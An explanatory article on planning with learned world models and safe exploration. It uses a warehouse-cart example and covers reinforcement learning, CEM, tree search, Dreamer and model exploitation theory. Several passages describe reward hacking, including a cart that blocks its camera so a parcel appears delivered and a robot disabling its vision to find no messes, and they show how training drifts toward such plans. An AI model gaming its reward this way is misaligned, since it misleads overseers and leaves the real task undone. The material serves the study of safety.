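# Training Planners on Predicted Consequences, and Exploring Safely

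## Background: agents, rewards and plans

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a system that chooses actions by predicting their results. It proposes candidate plans, predicts and scores the result of each, and keeps the plans that score well. Expert-level chess and Go programs work this way, as do many robots and some agents built on language models. The predictions are usually based on experience, and gathering experience means letting the system try actions whose results nobody knows yet. Safe exploration means trying such actions without causing unacceptable harm.

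Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods that use rewards to train a program to make a series of decisions.

### States, actions and rewards

A program that drives a warehouse cart to deliver a parcel to a packing desk is an example of an agent. The rest of the warehouse is its environment. A state is the full situation at one moment, including where the cart and parcel are, which aisles are clear and where people are walking. An action is anything the agent can do in one step, such as rolling forward a metre or stopping. A transition is the change from one state to the next after an action. Transitions can involve chance, since rolling forward a metre may end in a clear aisle or in a collision with someone who has just stepped out from behind a shelf.

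After each step the agent receives a reward, a single number that the designer has arranged to be high when things go well. The policy is the rule that gives an action for each situation. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, which often outputs a probability for each available action.

Researchers call a problem with these parts a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Real agents seldom see the whole state. The cart has camera images and a count of wheel turns, and has to infer the rest. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of an image containing a door, which could come from many different places. Likewise, if a computer calculates the reward from a camera image, the reward depends directly on the image and only indirectly on the state.

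One reward says little about a whole course of action. The return adds up the rewards from some step t onwards, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. According to Murphy, a value below 1 keeps the sum finite when a run has no end and favours reaching the goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that arrives in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so setting off for a desk ten steps away would not raise the cart's return. Chance can make the same policy produce different returns on different runs, so the usual aim is to raise the average, or expected, return.

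The discount factor also determines roughly how far ahead the agent looks. This effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps. At γ = 0.95 it is 20 steps, or two seconds if each step lasts a tenth of a second. The horizon is a rule of thumb, and rewards beyond it still count. In this example, the first 20 steps carry about 64 percent of the total weight, and a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.6 percent of its undiscounted value. An accident well past the horizon therefore barely lowers the return of the plan that caused it.

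Every run of the cart is short and comes to an end, so γ can be 1, which simplifies the sums. Suppose a delivery adds 20 to the return and each step subtracts 1. A route of twelve steps then has a return of 8, and a route of ten steps has a return of 10.

The same terms apply to a language-model agent. Its state includes the conversation so far and the files it can access, and its actions are the words and commands it produces. On a coding task, its reward might be 1 if the final code passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails.

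### Learning from trials and learning to predict

In its basic form, reinforcement learning repeats a short cycle. The agent acts for a while under its current policy and collects rewards. The training program works out what return followed each action, then adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high returns become likelier in similar situations. REINFORCE, a standard method that Murphy describes, makes the adjustment for each action by this rule, written here without discounting:

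θ ← θ + η (G − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

The letter θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy network, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. Moving θ in the direction ∇ log π(a | s) makes that action more probable, and η sets the size of the move. The baseline b is commonly an estimate of the average return from that state. The update makes an action more probable if its return was above b and less probable if it was below.

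Suppose the cart takes the twelve-step route half the time and the ten-step route the other half. The baseline is then 9. The shorter route scores one point above the baseline and the longer route one point below, so each update shifts probability towards the shorter route, until the cart rarely takes the longer one. Events that do not change the reward, such as the cart bumping a shelf without slowing down, do not affect the update.

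None of this can happen unless the cart tries the shorter route. Exploration means choosing actions for what the agent might learn from them, even when other actions look better on present knowledge. The simplest method, ε-greedy, usually takes the action that looks best but, with a small probability ε, picks a random action, which can be harmful.

Learning only from trials also takes many trials. In a computer game, these mainly use electricity. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that real-world attempts use up time, equipment and often human effort for supervision and resets, and that a failure may damage something or leave the robot unable to continue its original plan.

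The alternative is to learn a world model and plan inside it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a system that takes an internal estimate of the current state and a proposed action, and predicts the next state, the reward and, where the designers include one, a separate cost that stands for harm. A common method trains the model on recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that came next, by raising the probability the model assigns to what actually happened. The agent can then simulate thousands of deliveries without physically moving. It can do this to choose its next action, or during training to provide practice for a policy that later acts without using the model.

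*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on the term and proposes defining it as a compressed model of how the physical world changes, built with limited computing power. For planning, the narrower sense of Wang and colleagues is enough. In that sense, a world model differs from a policy, which gives an action and need not predict anything. World models overlap with simulators, but the two are not the same. Engineers can write a simulator by hand from physical equations, whose assumptions they can state and check, whereas the quality of a learned model depends on its data and how well it generalises from them.

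A world model therefore reduces the need for real trials but does not remove it. If one trip in ten through a passage ends in a collision, there is about a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) that ten training trips include no collisions, and a model trained on them may then predict that the passage is safe. The model may also omit information needed for safety. Wang and colleagues note that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something that matters for choosing a safe action. For example, a model that predicts delivery times perfectly may have no representation of people.

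### The score of a plan

A planner of this kind has three parts. A plan generator proposes candidates; it may be a search procedure, a trained policy or a language model. The world model predicts what each candidate would lead to, and an evaluator turns the prediction into a number. For a plan p that starts from state s, with M for the world model and E for the evaluator,

score(p) = E(M(s, p))

To score a plan, the evaluator scores the world model's prediction for that plan. In Murphy's version, the evaluator adds up the predicted rewards over a fixed number of steps, plus an estimate of the value of the final situation, and the planner picks the sequence of actions with the highest expected total. In other systems, the evaluator may be a second neural network or a person.

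The real world appears nowhere in the formula. Write W(s, p) for what would actually happen, and V for the value that the designer would put on that outcome with full knowledge of it. The gap between a plan's score and its true worth then splits into two parts:

score(p) − V(W(s, p)) = [E(M(s, p)) − E(W(s, p))] + [E(W(s, p)) − V(W(s, p))]

The first bracket is the error that comes from predicting the wrong outcome. The second is the error that would remain if the prediction were perfect, because the evaluator measures something other than what the designer cares about. Either error can make a bad plan rank first. Wang and colleagues separate prediction from evaluation for this reason, and give the example of a robot that approaches a partly hidden obstacle. The internal state no longer includes the obstacle, so the model wrongly predicts a clear path. The evaluator scores that prediction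 correctly, and the planner selects the path.

Errors in the evaluator's scores do harm by changing how the plans rank. If the evaluator overrates every plan by three points, the same plan still scores highest. But errors are seldom so even, and a planner that compares many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score tends to choose plans that the evaluator overrates. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls the planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model". The result is usually called model exploitation when the error is in the prediction, and reward hacking when it is in the reward.

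### Three plans for one parcel

In the warehouse example, the plan generator has produced three candidate plans. The reward is still 20 for a delivery and −1 for each step, with no penalty for collisions. A camera points at the cart's tray, and the software records a delivery when the camera image no longer shows a parcel there.

| Plan | What the cart does | Computed return | Chance of a collision | Does the parcel arrive? |
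|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Takes the long aisle | 8 | None | Yes |
| B | Takes a shortcut past workers | 10 | 10 percent | Yes |
| C | Blocks the camera, so that the parcel appears delivered | Above 10 | None | No |

Most people would want Plan A, but it has the lowest score. Choosing it over Plan B gives up two points of return, a fifth of what the shortcut earns. This kind of loss is called the safety tax, which is the performance, time or money given up by using a safer method. The warehouse can decide to accept this loss. Whether it still would if a rival's carts were taking the shortcut depends on competition, and improving the planner can't settle that.

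Plan B can beat Plan A because of a fault in either the evaluator or the model. The current reward doesn't penalize collisions, so Plan B would score 10 even if the model predicted them perfectly. Fixing this requires a different evaluator. If the designer subtracts 50 for each collision, Plan B's score under an accurate model falls to 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5, and Plan A wins. But if the model is based on ten recorded trips that happened to include no collision, Plan B still scores 10, and the designer needs better data. A separate limit on harm may also be needed, because arguably no number of saved steps should justify a one-in-ten chance of hitting someone.

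The direct way to learn the 10 percent figure is to send the cart down the shortcut many times and count the collisions, but a hundred trips would mean about ten collisions. Safe exploration became a named problem in AI safety when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) included it in a list of five. The paper gives the example of a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Researchers had already been studying the subject. The paper calls it arguably the most studied of the five, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments, cites a 2014 paper on it by Pecka and Svoboda.

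For Plan C, the world model correctly predicts a picture with no parcel in it, and the evaluator counts that picture as a delivery. Since blocking the lens takes fewer steps than any real trip to the desk, Plan C scores higher than both honest plans. Amodei and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a cleaning robot might disable its own vision so that it finds no messes. One response is to look for a reward that such tampering cannot satisfy. Another is to have an overseer read the plan before the cart moves, because the plan includes an instruction to block the camera, while the recorded result shows only a completed delivery.

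## How plans are generated, scored and learned from

The warehouse example started with three finished plans and their predicted returns, but a working planner has to produce both. This section explains prediction first, because a plan generator uses the scores of earlier candidates to find better ones.

### Training a world model

A world model learns from recorded transitions, and its designers must choose what it should predict besides the reward. The most direct choice is the next camera image, but predicting it takes a lot of computation. A colour image of 640 by 360 pixels contains 691,200 numbers, and in a warehouse most of them encode floor and shelving.

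Many systems predict a latent state instead. This is a shorter list of numbers, z, that a network called an encoder computes from the observation o. A second network, h, predicts the next latent state from the present one and an action:

zₜ = enc(oₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = h(zₜ, aₜ)

The hat marks a prediction. To look ten steps ahead, the planner applies h ten times, using each output as the next input, and never has to draw an image. A simple training rule minimizes the sum of two squared errors, one for the latent state and one for the reward:

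loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − enc(oₜ₊₁)‖² + (r̂ₜ − rₜ)²

With the first term alone, the encoder can give every image the same z, which makes the prediction always right but uninformative. A common remedy is to add a decoder, a network that rebuilds the image from z, and to penalize its errors too. But rebuilding images can steer an agent towards details that are visually rich but irrelevant to the task, according to Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026). The lab trained a version without a decoder, and notes that earlier attempts of this kind had done worse on hard benchmarks.

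A compact latent state can save a lot of computation. In the comparisons in *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026), two latent models have about 15 million parameters (adjustable numbers) each, while a video-generating model has 1.3 billion. The difference in computation grows during planning because every candidate plan needs its own predictions. *WorldPlanner* (Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues, 2025) cites a robot planner built on Cosmos, a large video model, that took up to several minutes per decision while looking only one step ahead.

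A large latent model can still be fast. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained the two-billion-parameter model behind Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent, on 2,541 hours of video of people playing Minecraft. It generates 21 frames a second on one processor, slightly faster than the game runs. It learned mostly from the video alone. With key presses and mouse movements for only 100 of those hours, it achieved 85 percent of the benefit of having them for every hour on one measure of prediction accuracy, and 100 percent on another. A person then used the model as if it were the game to try 16 tasks, such as building a wall and riding a boat, and 14 worked, compared with five in the best earlier model.

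The model's input covers only the last 9.6 seconds of play, though. A warehouse model with the same memory would have no record of a worker who walked behind a shelf ten seconds ago.

### Ensembles and epistemic uncertainty

A trained network returns a prediction for any action, including actions unlike any in its data. One way to detect predictions that the data don't support is to train an ensemble of several models that differ in their random starting weights and often in which part of the data they are trained on. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful, because they were all fitted to the same facts, but their predictions can diverge where there is little data to constrain them.

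Suppose five models predict the chance of a collision in two passages. They give 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 percent for a passage with thousands of recorded trips, and 1, 2, 5, 12 and 30 percent for a passage with almost no records. Both sets average 10 percent, so a planner that used only the averages would treat the passages alike. The uncertainty in the first passage comes from chance, because people sometimes step out, and more data would not reduce it. The spread in the second passage, a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, indicates epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. A designer can make the planner avoid actions with a large spread, or seek them out in order to learn.

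Agreement among the models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because if all five learned from the same ten trips without a collision, they may all predict that the passage is safe even if it isn't.

### Searching for a plan

The simplest generator is random shooting. It draws many random action sequences, runs each through the world model, scores the results and keeps the best sequence. If any plan in the top 1 percent will do, 100 draws have a 63 percent chance of including one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Long plans that need precision are much harder to find. With three steering choices at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 possible sequences. If only one works, 1,000 draws have less than a 2 percent chance of including it.

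The cross-entropy method (CEM) makes its draws in rounds. Each round samples candidates from a probability distribution, scores them, and moves the distribution towards the best few, called the elites. Suppose the cart has to choose one steering value a, whose predicted cost is (a − 1.5)², and the first round happens to draw six values:

| Steering value | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
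| Predicted cost | 12.25 | 6.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Kept? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The elites are 1 and 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.5 and 1.7 for the original six. The next round samples in a narrow band around 1.5, which happens to be the value with the lowest predicted cost, although nobody had tried it. CEM uses only the predicted cost, so if the true cost were (a + 1)² because of a slope in the floor that is missing from the data, CEM would still settle on 1.5, at a true cost of 6.25.

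For a longer plan, CEM keeps a separate mean and spread for each action in the sequence. In the version Khorrambakht and colleagues use, elites with higher rewards count for more, and a set minimum on the spread keeps the search from narrowing to a single plan too early.

Tree search builds plans piece by piece and spends most of its predictions on beginnings that have gone well. Khorrambakht and colleagues describe four repeated steps. The planner walks down the tree of plans it has already tried, picking the most promising branch at each fork. At the end of that path it adds new continuations, simulates what might follow, and adds the resulting score to the running total of every situation on the path. To choose between branches, it computes

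UCB1 = V/n + c √(ln N / n)

where V is the branch's total score so far, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to the fork, and c sets how much to favour neglected branches. Take c = 1 and a fork with 20 visits. A branch with an average score of 0.6 over 15 visits gets 1.05. A branch that averages 0.5 over 5 visits gets 1.27, so the search tries that one next, even though its average is lower.

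DeepMind introduced MuZero, the landmark system of this kind, in 2019. Its predecessor AlphaZero looked ahead using the exact rules of chess or Go. MuZero instead learned a latent model from its own games. The model predicted only what the search used: rewards, likely good moves and the value of a position (the expected return from there). MuZero played at least as well as AlphaZero.

A robot arm can move in too many ways for a search to branch on every possible movement. In *WorldPlanner*, a network trained on a few hours of unstructured object handling proposes short sequences of movements, and the search branches on those. Because the proposals resemble the recorded movements, the search mostly stays close to the data the world model was trained on.

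If the world model is a neural network, the planner can also calculate how a small change to each action would change the predicted cost, and adjust the whole plan in the direction that lowers it. This is planning by gradients:

a ← a − η × (slope of the predicted cost at a)

For the cart's steering cost, the slope is 2(a − 1.5). Starting at −2 with η = 0.25, the value moves to −0.25, then to 0.625, then to 1.06, halving the remaining error each time. This takes three predictions, where CEM needed six to do the same. But the method only moves toward lower cost, and *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) shows that a successful plan often has to move away from the goal first, for example to get around an obstacle. Long plans are also difficult because the calculation has to pass back through every application of the model and becomes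 unstable.

Psenka and colleagues tested planners on Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block to a target position. CEM's success rate fell from 61.4 percent with 40-step plans to 2.8 percent with 80-step plans. Plain gradient planning fell from 51.0 to 6.4 percent. Their own planner, GRASP, adjusts guesses about the intermediate states alongside the actions and adds random noise to escape dead ends. Its success rate fell from 59.0 to 10.4 percent. These figures measure success inside the learned model, not how often the plans would work on a real block.

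To avoid relying on a long plan, most planners carry out only the first action or the first few, then look at the new situation and plan again. Engineers call this model predictive control. If the cart's wheels turn it one degree further than predicted at every step, a 20-step plan carried out without replanning ends 20 degrees off course, while a cart that replans after each step starts every plan from its true heading. In *WorldPlanner*, a fast CEM planner corrects the movements as the robot goes, and a large enough departure from the plan triggers a new tree search. Replanning corrects errors that the robot can see and still undo, so it doesn't help if the first action hits someone.

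### Generators that learn from scores

All these methods plan from scratch at each decision, which can be slow. The alternative is to plan in advance and store the results in a policy. *World Models* (2026), a survey, calls this background planning and describes it as spreading the computation over training so that the finished agent can act quickly without a search.

In Dreamer, the best-known family of such agents, the policy practises inside the world model. Starting from a recorded situation, the policy picks an action, the world model predicts the next latent state and reward, and the two continue for a fixed number of steps. A second network, the critic, estimates the value of each state, including the last one, so that later rewards still count. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the target that combines the two, written here with R for the target and v for the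 critic's estimate:

Rₜ = r̂ₜ + γ[(1 − λ) v(zₜ₊₁) + λRₜ₊₁]

At λ = 0, the target is one predicted reward plus the critic's estimate of the rewards after it. At λ = 1, the target adds up all the predicted rewards and uses the critic only to estimate the rewards after those. Values in between mix the two. Training then makes actions with high targets more likely, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the rewards are predicted.

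Dreamer's progress is easiest to follow in Minecraft, where an experienced player needs about 20 minutes and a long chain of tools to obtain a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced the first agent to find diamonds from scratch without human data. Its world model learned from the agent's own play, so the agent had to make its mistakes in the game. Dreamer 4 trained without playing the game at all. Hafner and colleagues trained its world model on recordings of other players, then taught a policy to imitate those players and a reward predictor to recognize completed tasks. Finally, they improved the policy on runs simulated by the world model. They chose to train without live play because letting a partly trained policy control a physical robot is often unsafe.

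In 1,000 hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 percent and an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, and it obtained a diamond in 0.7 percent. An agent built on a pretrained vision-language model and trained to imitate the same players made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent. A fixed list of smaller tasks guided Dreamer 4 from one stage to the next, and it did not plan the whole route to a diamond in imagination. Its discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, or 17 seconds of play.

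Mirror, a newer agent, holds the record for learning from recordings alone. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* that it obtained diamonds in 5.5 percent of 128 games, nearly eight times Dreamer 4's rate. But each figure rests on about seven successful games, and the two groups divided the task into stages differently. Mirror generates plans with a 14-billion-parameter video model, which draws the next few frames of a successful game. A second network works out which keys and mouse movements would produce those frames, and the video model then draws new ones from wherever the player actually ended up. Mirror follows what human players tended to do and doesn't score alternatives, so the quality of its plans is limited by the quality of the recordings.

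A policy trained in imagination is also exposed to its world model's mistakes. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), errors "compound along the trajectories" that the policy chooses. As training changes the policy, it reaches new situations, where the world model is least reliable. For this reason, World-VLA-Loop, a robot-training method that the survey describes, keeps adding the updated policy's runs to the world model's training data.

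Search and learning can also improve each other. MuZero used its policy network to suggest moves to the search, then trained the network to match the share of visits the search gave each move. If the search visits three moves 70, 20 and 10 times, training pushes the network towards probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the next search starts from better suggestions. *Bootstrap Off-Policy with World Model* applies the same loop to planners with a learned model. The policy proposes an initial plan, the planner improves it, and the policy is trained on the improved actions.

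Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, instead train a network to improve a plan. Their system, RP1, starts with a plan in which every action is zero. It runs the plan through the world model, has a critic estimate how many steps the final state is from the goal, and calculates how a small change to each action would affect that estimate. The network receives the plan, the estimate and these gradients, and outputs a revised plan. It is trained to make revisions that lower the critic's estimate. RP1 runs the world model nine times per decision, compared with 9,000 times for CEM.

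The table gives success rates on three simulated tasks, all using the same type of world model. In TwoRoom, an agent has to reach a goal that may lie behind a wall. In Reacher, a two-part arm has to match a target position closely, and in Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. L2O-MPC is an earlier learned planner that imitates a hand-designed one. The results for CEM and the gradient planner use whichever of two scoring methods worked better for them.

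| Planner | Model runs per decision | TwoRoom, goal 100 steps away | Reacher, strict tolerance | Cube, goal 25 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 9,000 | 73.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| Gradient planning | 3,000 | 68.0% | 71.7% | 77.3% |
| L2O-MPC | 256 | 92.7% | 46.7% | 64.0% |
| RP1 | 9 | 99.3% | 95.3% | 92.7% |

The Cube figures overstate every planner's ability, since doing nothing counts as success in 56 percent of those trials. On one processor, RP1 was 13 times faster than CEM when planning for a single robot and 67 times faster for 50 at once. But RP1 has to be retrained for each new world model and planning distance.

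In some cases, the choice of score mattered as much as the choice of planner. A common shortcut is to score a predicted state by its distance from the goal in latent space. Sommer and Schilling prove that accurate prediction does not make this distance meaningful, since two world models can both predict perfectly and still differ on which of two goals is nearer. In TwoRoom, a spot just behind the wall can look close but require a long detour. CEM reached the far goals there in 13.3 percent of trials with latent distance as the score and in 73.0 percent with the trained critic. The critic does not always help, however. In Reacher, it lowered CEM's success rate from 80.3 to 63.3 percent.

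### Language models that predict results

A language-model agent can act as its own world model. Before clicking a link, it describes what each possible click would probably lead to, a scorer rates the descriptions, and the agent takes the action whose description scores highest. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a text world model as anything that takes a state and an action and returns a written account of the next state. The account can describe the whole state or only what changes. Describing only the changes suits web pages, because a page can run to thousands of words while a click alters a few elements.

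Li and colleagues cite a study in which trained models predicted the next state correctly about 99 percent of the time in simple text-based environments. If the errors are independent, the chance of 50 correct predictions in a row is only about 61 percent.

Looking ahead seems to help. WebDreamer, a method of this kind, raised the success rate of a web agent based on GPT-4o from 26.0 to 37.0 percent on Online-Mind2Web, a set of web tasks. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) questions the usual explanation, arguing that writing out a simulation mainly makes the agent restate what it already believes about each action, which can improve the choice even when the predicted page is wrong. If so, a higher success rate is poor evidence that the predictions are accurate, and an overseer who reads them to check a plan should not treat it as a reason to trust them.

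Accurate predictions also help an agent only if it uses them well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try actions in an exact copy of their environment before acting in the real one. Most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average with the copy than without it, and some models rarely used it when it was optional. These models dated from 2024 and 2025, and training can target the skill directly. Li and colleagues describe Dyna-Think, which trains an agent to predict results as part of its reasoning. Of three training targets, the most effective was a written critique of how the simulated result differed from the real one. Other developers use text world models as practice environments for agents.

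The strongest language-model agents can get far with little simulation if real mistakes do little harm. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four general-purpose coding agents the goal of defeating the game's final dragon. The agents wrote and ran 2,783 short programs, read the results, shared lessons and succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, at a cost of about $520. Their players died 605 times, which was harmless only because it was a game. The agents controlled their players through a software library, while Dreamer 4 and Mirror had to work with keys and pixels, so the results are not directly comparable.

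### Searching against a score and training against it

A search at run time compares the candidate plans for one decision and picks the one with the highest score. Training in advance changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring plans become more probable in all similar situations. Both methods rely on the score alone to distinguish good plans from bad ones.

Take the three warehouse plans again, with scores of 8 for Plan A and 10 for Plan B. Suppose that Plan C, blocking the camera, takes five steps, which gives it 15. A search that considers all three picks Plan C at once. A policy that starts by choosing each plan a third of the time has an average score of 11, which serves as the baseline. In a standard softmax policy, each plan has an adjustable weight, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that weight. One averaged REINFORCE update changes the weight by

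η × (the plan's probability) × (its score − the average score)

With η = 0.3, one update changes the probabilities from 33 percent each to about 24 percent for A, 29 percent for B and 48 percent for C. Further updates raise C's probability towards 100 percent. Neither procedure depends on whether the parcel arrives.

The generator does limit what the score can select. If it never proposes blocking the camera, no search will choose that plan. This is a side benefit of proposing only movements that resemble recorded ones, as *WorldPlanner* does. Dreamer 4 has a looser restraint, a penalty for departing from the policy that imitates human players. If training maximizes the average score minus β times such a penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions), the best policy gives each plan a probability proportional to

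(its probability under imitation) × exp(score / β)

Suppose human drivers took the safe route on 60 percent of trips, took the shortcut on almost all the rest, and blocked the camera once in a million trips. The trained cart blocks the camera on about 0.03 percent of its trips with β = 1, and on more than 99 percent with β = 0.25. Whether the penalty is sufficient depends on both β and the size of the error in the score.

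If the warehouse corrects the score by replacing the camera check with a reliable one, a searching planner uses the new score at its next decision, but a trained policy keeps blocking the camera until someone retrains it. The trained policy also produces no list of rejected plans and their expected results for an overseer to read before it acts, unless its designers have added a prediction step.

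## Plans that exploit errors in the world model

A world model can be wrong without changing which plan the planner picks. With a 50-point penalty for each collision, Plan A in the warehouse (the long aisle) is worth 8, and Plan B (the shortcut, with a 10 percent chance of a collision) is worth 5. If the world model estimates the chance of a collision at 5 percent, Plan B scores 7.5 and the planner still picks Plan A. If it estimates 3 percent, Plan B scores 8.5 and the cart takes the shortcut.

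*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds its definition of model exploitation on reversed rankings of this kind. Write J_W(π) for the expected return of a policy π in the real world and J_M(π) for its expected return in the world model. The model is exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_W(π) > J_W(π′) and J_M(π′) > J_M(π)

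Under this definition, whether a model passes depends on the order in which it ranks policies, not on the size of its prediction errors. Reward hacking also involves a reversed ranking, but there the reward is wrong and the predictions may be right. Robotics researchers call it a sim-to-real gap when a controller works in a simulator but fails on the real robot, which is often the same problem in a hand-written model. The phrase "model exploitation" became common only after 2018, although researchers had written about exploiting model errors since the 1990s.

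### Why the best-scoring plan is overrated

Suppose a planner is choosing among equally good plans, and the model's score for each contains an independent random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, which is the one with the highest error. If the errors are normally distributed, the model overrates the chosen plan by an average of about 1.5 with 10 candidates, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. This effect is called the optimizer's curse, a name that *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler.

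A longer search can still find a better plan, even if the planner overrates the plan it picks. Suppose the plans' true values vary as much as the errors in their predicted values. On average, half of the winner's predicted lead over the average plan is real, and the other half is error. Searching 1,000 candidates instead of 10 raises the winner's true value from 1.1 to 2.3 above the average plan, and raises its overrating by the same amount.

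A longer search does harm when a few of the model's errors are larger than any real advantage. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 sends the cart through a gap between shelves that is too narrow, and that the model wrongly predicts a quick delivery worth 15. No plan that the model predicts accurately scores above 8. A random search of 10 candidates has a 1 percent chance of including one of the flawed plans. With 300 candidates the chance is 26 percent, and with 9,000 it is above 99.9 percent. CEM can find such a plan sooner, because each round samples near the last round's best plans.

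A gap between predicted and actual return is therefore weak evidence of exploitation. At the shortest planning horizon in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner's executed plans returned about 2 less than predicted. The gap was nearly the same for all planners and, according to the paper, was to be expected from how the value estimate had been fitted.

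### How far ahead an imperfect model can plan

The main theorem of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is that almost every imperfect world model has a reversed pair of policies. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, with every state reachable. The set of policies must contain an open subset, meaning at least one policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. The theorem excludes cases where every policy has the same return, and models that rank all the policies in their true order.

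The warehouse example shows why the open subset matters. The model that puts the collision chance at 5 percent correctly ranks Plan A, the long aisle (8), above Plan B, the shortcut (7.5), and both above staying in the dock (0). But a policy can also mix plans. A cart that takes the long aisle 70 percent of the time and otherwise stays in the dock has an average return of 5.6, both in the model and in reality. The shortcut averages 7.5 in the model but 5 in reality, so the model wrongly ranks it above the mixture.

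The general proof compares how a small change in the action probabilities would change the return in the model and in the real world. If the two directions of steepest increase differ at some policy, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, so the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If the directions agree throughout the open subset, they must agree everywhere, because each return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and such functions can't agree in one region and differ in another. The model would then rank all policies correctly, contradicting the theorem's assumption that it doesn't.

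The result also holds if the set contains only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. It does not apply to a short list of fixed plans, which an imperfect model may well rank correctly.

It also doesn't show that reversals are large or common, or that a planner will run into one. The mixture in the warehouse is harmless, since Plan A comes first in both rankings. To deal with size, the paper introduces a tolerance ε and counts a reversal only if the model and the real world each favour opposite policies by more than ε. Let δ be the model's worst error, defined as the largest total variation distance between the predicted and true chances of the next state, over all states and actions. Total variation distance is the biggest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any one event. For rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε can occur as long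 as the effective horizon is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If the tolerance is 1, which is the most a single step can earn, this reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model with one hundredth of the error.

The limit is exact in the worst case. For example, a machine with two buttons gives a reward of 1 at every step until it breaks down for good. The left button is safe and the right one breaks the machine 1 percent of the time, but the model swaps them. At an effective horizon of 11, always pressing left is worth 11 and always pressing right is worth 11/1.1 = 10. The model therefore ranks right above left by exactly 1, when left is actually better by 1.

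Most cases are milder. The paper gives two small examples with a horizon of 10 and very inaccurate models (δ = 0.81 and 0.64). The largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, compared with the formula's upper bounds of 8.79 and 8.52, respectively.

The formula gives a useful guarantee only under strict conditions. In the warehouse, the reward for one step runs from −51 to 19, and the tolerance scales with that 70-point range. To exclude reversals of more than 3 points with a model error of 0.001, the effective horizon can be no longer than about 7 steps, which is shorter than either route. Designers also rarely know δ, because it is the error for the worst state and action, including ones that nobody has recorded, while tests on held-out data measure an average. The theory also doesn't yet extend to continuous states and actions, which robots have.

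Average prediction error can be a poor guide to planning performance. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained versions of LeWorldModel (LeWM), a small latent world model, in TwoRoom. The least accurate version, with a relative one-step prediction error of 0.829, reached distant goals in 80 percent of trials. The versions with errors of 0.410 and 0.116 reached them in 14 and 26 percent. A follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), attributes the failures on distant goals to the planning objective, not to prediction. That fits Sommer and Schilling's earlier result that latent distance is a bad score in TwoRoom, and it means these failures are not model exploitation in the strict sense.

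### When a longer search makes plans worse

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether real planners run into harmful reversals, using world models that other groups had released. Each problem consisted of a starting picture and a goal picture. The planner searched for 25 actions whose predicted end state was as close as possible to the goal in latent space. CEM considered 300 candidate plans in each of 30 iterations. A robot usually carries out only the final plan, but Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in a simulator after every iteration, always from the same starting point, to see whether more searching had improved it.

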